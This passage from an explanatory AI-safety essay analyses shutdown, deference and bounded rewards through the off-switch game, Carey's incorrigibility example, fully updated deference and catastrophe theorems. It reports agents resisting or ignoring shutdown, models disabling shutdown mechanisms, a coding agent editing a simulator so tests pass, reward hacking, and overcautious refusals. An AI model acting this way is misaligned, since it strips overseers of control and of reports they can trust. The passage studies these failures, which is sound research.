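| No training | | 2% |
| Activation steering | Adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on worked examples of the right choice | about 70% |
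| Tie training | Adds examples in which the best options are exactly equal | about 70% |

Caution partly carried over across 98 orders of magnitude. The researchers found similar effects in four other models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the result isn't consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. Even the best-trained models rebelled about 30% of the time. At that rate, an AI making ten such choices independently would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating every time.

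The money in these questions was also imaginary, so a model that chose the modest payment might act differently if it had a real opportunity to rebel.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model risk-averse by describing the character they wanted instead of training it on specific choices. They wrote twelve short descriptions, each with 8 to 13 traits and *k* = 0.01. A copy of the model with the description in its prompt acted as the teacher, and they trained the model to give similar answers without the prompt. The training questions covered 960 open-ended situations, such as personal finance and charity grants, and none used the benchmark's menus of numerical gambles.

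They tested two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the standard benchmark, character training was competitive with direct training on small gambles. They then changed the format, for instance by placing the decision within a longer task or having the model act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the gambles. For the Gemma models, training on the gambles worked as well as character training or better.

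The Qwen figures come from the best of twelve versions, and the average Qwen version learned the character much less well than the average Gemma version. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down the favourable gamble in every item that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. This could make deals more expensive, because Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, until people can evaluate it years later. If an AI discounts the future by 10% a year, the $394 payment would have to rise to about $633 if made after five years. At 50% a year, it would have to be nearly $3,000.

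### The agent's money and the overseer's values

Diminishing returns limit how strongly an agent seeks resources, but they don't determine what it believes the overseer wants. If leaving the shared drive alone earns the assistant no more money than tidying it, diminishing returns on money don't affect the choice. An assistant that averages its two hypotheses will still leave the drive alone when M is a million.

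Thornley and MacAskill intend an AI's caution with its own money to be separate from the risks it takes on others' behalf. They compare a risk-averse AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but has a bonus that rewards taking risks with the fund's money. They also conjecture that training an AI to be cautious about money could affect its other values. An AI that valued paperclips linearly and could always buy them at the same price would value money linearly too, so making it cautious about money might change how it values paperclips. Even then, training would change how much the AI values each additional paperclip without correcting its goal of getting paperclips.

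Dhoot and colleagues found that risk aversion in the Gemma models carried over weakly to decisions about saving lives and about money for a user. Caution that spreads to the overseer's affairs can itself cause damage. For example, the archivist's agent saved 99 records instead of taking a 98% chance of saving a million.

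## Asking the overseer, and errors all hypotheses share

None of the designs so far consult the overseer before acting. An agent that is unsure what its overseer wants can often propose an action and wait for approval. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this option in a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot can do one of three things:

- Act immediately, which is worth some amount U to the human. The robot doesn't know U.
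- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Proposing is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Compared with the better of the other two choices, the robot gains the smaller of these amounts by proposing:

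- P(U > 0) × (average of U when it is positive)
- P(U < 0) × (average loss when U is negative)

The first amount is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting immediately. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by proposing the action, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob then gains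 only 0.5 by asking, so even a slight downside to asking could outweigh the gain.

### A floor on losses

In the only-copy example, the assistant has credence 0.9 that the file is junk. Deleting it gains 1 if it is junk and loses 1,000 if it isn't, so the expected reward is −99.1, compared with 0 for keeping it. If the assistant asks first and the overseer answers correctly, the assistant deletes the file only if it is junk, which has an expected reward of 0.9 before subtracting the value of the overseer's time. If that time is worth 0.2, asking is worth 0.7 and is the best option.

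Now suppose the designers put a floor of −1 on the reward. Deleting has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 from asking, so the assistant deletes the file without asking. In the overseer's units, the expected result falls from 0.7 to −99.1.

| Floor on losses | Expected reward for deleting | Most the assistant would pay to ask | Choice if asking costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
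| None | −99.1 | 0.9 | Asks |
| −9 | 0 | 0.9 | Asks |
| −2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Either |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Deletes |

This follows from the influence bound. Checking an unlikely hypothesis can't be worth more than its credence times the width of the scale, because that is the most the agent can expect to lose by ignoring it. The assistant will give up 0.2 reward to check a hypothesis with credence 0.1 only if the floor is at −2 or lower. The floor has to be at −200 or lower for a credence of 0.001, and at −200,000 or lower for one in a million. A designer who wants the assistant to check for rare disasters therefore needs a very wide scale, which also gives a mugger's threats more influence.

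The designers could instead reduce the penalty for asking. If it is below 0.1, the assistant asks even with a floor of −1. Benavoli and colleagues advise an overseer who values supervision not to attach a penalty to the messages she sends the agent, which in their model include her answers when it defers to her. The designers could also require confirmation before any deletion that the assistant can't undo. That rule works on any reward scale, but the assistant has to recognize which deletions it can't undo.

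### Unreliable answers

Asking helps only if the overseer's answers depend on what is good for them. If the off switch worked at random, the robot would never do better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options, acting without asking or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to let the toddler switch it off.

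They model an imperfect human who is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gains the following by waiting:

σ² × (average slope of the human's approval) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how quickly the human's probability of approving increases with U. The robot is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad or when the human is erratic.

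Neth points out that the robot might also misunderstand a sensible answer. In the second hotel example, suppose Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability *e*. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob does better by booking without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%.

A floor on losses also makes the assistant underestimate the harm from misreading an answer. If it misreads 2% of answers about the file and asking carries no penalty, asking and following the answer is worth 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 100, or about −1.1. Without a floor, the assistant keeps the file. With a floor of −1, following the answer appears to be worth 0.88, so the assistant asks and sometimes deletes the only copy because it misread a no.

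Benavoli and colleagues describe how designers can make a rational person look unreliable. People who compare answers for AI training usually have to pick one, so someone who can't rank two answers may choose differently each time. An agent that treats this inconsistency as error, and is certain of its own estimate of what the person wants, then has a reason to ignore them. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare the answers.

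Even if the overseer's answers are perfect, some agents may prefer not to learn them. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation if the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, as in Buchak's theory, sometimes prefer to avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent can't be sure that it will update correctly. Neth argues that any such doubt creates situations in which the agent should refuse free information, but doesn't show how common those situations are.

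### Too many questions

Without a bound, an unlikely hypothesis can make the assistant ask far too often. Suppose M is 1,000,000 in the shared-drive case, each question lowers the reward by 0.2, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. If the overseer says "tidy", the assistant's credence in Hypothesis 2 falls from 0.001 to about 0.00001. Leaving the drive alone is still worth about 10, while tidying is worth 1, so the assistant asks again. After a second "tidy", leaving the drive alone is worth only about 0.1, so the assistant tidies.

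If M is a trillion, the assistant needs five confirmations. Asking for them would subtract almost as much reward as a tidy drive adds, so it leaves the drive alone without asking. If each question subtracted less, it would ask, and every further millionfold increase in M would require about three more confirmations. When rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, checking Hypothesis 2 is worth at most 0.001, so the assistant tidies without asking.

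Asking doesn't help if the unlikely hypothesis predicts the same answers as the likely one. Suppose that, under Hypothesis 2, the court has also forbidden the overseer to mention the order. The overseer would then say "tidy" under either hypothesis, so the assistant's credence never changes. With M at 1,000,000, it leaves the drive alone however often the overseer tells it to tidy.

*The Off-Switch Game* warns designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In its simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that an overly uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful.

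### When the right hypothesis is missing

Suppose it has never occurred to the assistant that a file might be the only copy. Deleting the file is best under all its hypotheses, so it expects to gain nothing by asking and deletes the file without asking if asking has any downside. A bounded scale doesn't help, because the hypotheses contain no extreme numbers to limit and bounding the scale doesn't add the missing hypothesis.

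Benavoli and colleagues simulated a milder version of this overconfidence. They generated 1,000 random utility functions and gave an agent 30 noisy comparisons from each. The agent never deferred to the human when it kept only its best estimate of the utility function, but it sometimes deferred when it also estimated its uncertainty, even roughly.

But an agent can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask about the colour but not about the paperclips, because all its hypotheses assume that it should make them.

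Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programmer gets a sign wrong. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot doesn't know θ but can learn about it from the human's instructions. In 10% of cases, the programmer has entered 2 + 52θ by mistake, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, and ignores any instruction to shut down.

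With probability 0.05, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the human gets −50, which adds −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions the human gives. Bounding the robot's rewards wouldn't help, because the risky action ranks first for both values of θ and stays first on any scale that preserves the order.

Carey also considers a robot hard-coded to obey shutdown instructions. The human can then get an average of 0.9 by taking the safe 1 when the robot works properly and shutting it down when it doesn't. That protection fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the human can shut it down. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a robot that works properly would then shut down too.

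Goals can also be wrong in a less obvious way, by being incomplete. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that an agent with limited effort spends too little of it on any quality that its evaluation leaves out. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives the unmeasured quality half as much weight as the measured one. It then spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, when an even split would be best. This result follows almost directly from the paper's assumption that evaluation affects the agent's priorities. The paper's argument about scale is more informative. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact badly, and an agent with 100 has 4,950, so designers may struggle to test them all.

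### When the agent has learned all it can

Critics of assistance games also object that an uncertain agent defers only for as long as it has something to learn. The objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, runs as follows:

1. The agent accepts a veto because the overseer knows something about the goal that the agent doesn't.
2. The agent may be able to learn the same thing in other ways, for example by watching what people do.
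3. Once it has learned everything it can, a veto tells it nothing new. It averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a single fixed reward function.
4. If the agent foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then pursue the goal itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the human at the switch, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. In the file example, suppose searching old emails would tell the assistant as much as asking the overseer would, but reduce the reward by 0.05 instead of 0.2. Searching is then worth 0.85 and asking 0.7, so the assistant searches instead of asking.

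If the emails show correctly whether the file is the only copy, the overseer loses nothing. Defenders of assistance games give a more general version of this reply. They argue that if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and the agent learns well, it ends up wanting what the overseer wants, so its refusal to defer does no harm. On this view, the real problem is that the agent's hypotheses may leave out the truth, or that it may interpret evidence wrongly.

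This only moves the difficulty. As Carey argues, a shutdown button is meant to work when everything else has failed, including the designers' attempt to give the agent the right hypotheses. If those hypotheses exclude the truth, more evidence can make the agent confident in a wrong one. A bounded scale limits how much the hypotheses the agent considers unlikely can affect its decisions, but those might be the only ones that favor stopping.

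### Bounded true rewards and a very capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that an agent can do great damage even when the overseer's values are bounded. In the paper's model, the true reward for every outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designers write a proxy reward without knowing which situation the agent will face. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximizes the proxy.

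Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designers' wishes, like a humanoid robot that falls over and lies there because its network is untrained. Its best average true reward is V₀. The second is highly capable but maximizes a goal unrelated to the designers' wishes. Its best average true reward is V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. They focus on cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is much higher, because a capable agent with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world, while an incompetent one leaves it mostly as it was.

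Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀:

information ≥ (1/α) × KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, respectively. The other factor, α, measures how reliably a capable agent can produce a particular outcome. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which the agent could produce it, averaged over possible environments, and α is the largest of these averages.

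If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If α is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so collecting that many bits would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. One outcome in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million. This is like giving every outcome one of a million labels at random and then drawing a label. Only outcomes with that label are possible, and the agent picks the one the proxy ranks highest.

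The designers don't know which label will come up, so the proxy needs a good first choice for most of the million labels. Raising the probability of a safe first choice from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 4 bits, needed separately for each label, or about 4 million bits in total.

Bounding the proxy can't supply this information about the true reward, because the clipped or squashed scores depend only on the original ones. The theorem also applies to an average of several hypotheses if the agent doesn't keep learning what the designers want, because the average is itself a proxy reward.

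Theorem 1 makes the very strong assumption that the agent can learn nothing about the reward for one outcome from the reward for any other. People's preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday doesn't want one on Tuesday either. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are independent of which outcomes are possible.

Theorem 2 partly relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards in different groups are still independent. The agent only has to reach some outcome in a safe group, which may be much easier. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome is possible in one environment in a million, independently of the others. Then at least one outcome from a given group is possible in about one environment in 1,000, and the information required falls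 by a factor of about 1,000. Marklund and colleagues expect a much smaller reduction, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments.

How far the result applies to real systems depends on how much structure human preferences have. If a few general principles cover most outcomes, a short description could be enough, and neither theorem covers that case. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can typically rule out a failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, risking a catastrophic blackout.

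They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL

where KL measures how far it has moved from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and λ sets how hard it optimizes. However few bits the designers can provide, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ give a better average result than V₀. The only condition is that those uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem doesn't tell designers how to find the proxy or the value of λ, but it gives another reason to limit how the agent chooses, as quantilizers do, instead of only limiting its rewards.

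They also suggest that the agent keep learning what the designers want while it works, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. A floor on losses could undermine this remedy by making the questions seem not worth asking.

### Putting obedience above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues respond to the shutdown problem with non-Archimedean preferences, which drop the assumption that enough of one good can always outweigh another. They cite experiments in which earlier language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

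A simple way to keep an agent from refusing to shut down is to give it a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 10 and each task is worth at most 1, the agent shuts down when it has five tasks left. With eleven tasks left, it could earn 11 by continuing, so it might refuse. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but then the agent couldn't tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2.

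Benavoli and colleagues instead give each option two separate scores, one for obedience and one for the task. The agent compares obedience first and uses the task scores only to break ties. They prove that this lexicographic rule satisfies their requirements for shutdown however many tasks there are. They would build the rule into the agent, because it might not learn the rule from examples. If the examples don't record whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the agent learns whichever choice was more common.

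A bound can achieve something similar when the agent is certain which actions are obedient. If the designers cap the total reward for all tasks at 1, a bonus of 2 is enough for any number of tasks.

The two designs differ when actions carry risk. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a robot with "do not kill" as its top rule might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some chance of killing someone. With a finite penalty, the robot can weigh that risk against the coffee. If a death carries a penalty of 1,000 and the coffee is worth 0.01, the robot drives when the chance of a death is below 1 in 100,000. Lexicographic priority brings back the problem that bounded scales were meant to solve, since even the smallest probability of breaking the top rule outweighs everything below it. If obeying a court order came first for the office assistant, a one-in-a-trillion chance of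 such an order would make it leave the shared drive alone.

Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to handle than most rules because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. But an agent can still doubt whether the overseer sent an instruction. If it puts its chance of obeying correctly above any amount of task reward, it will always choose another check over work if the check makes it even slightly more certain.
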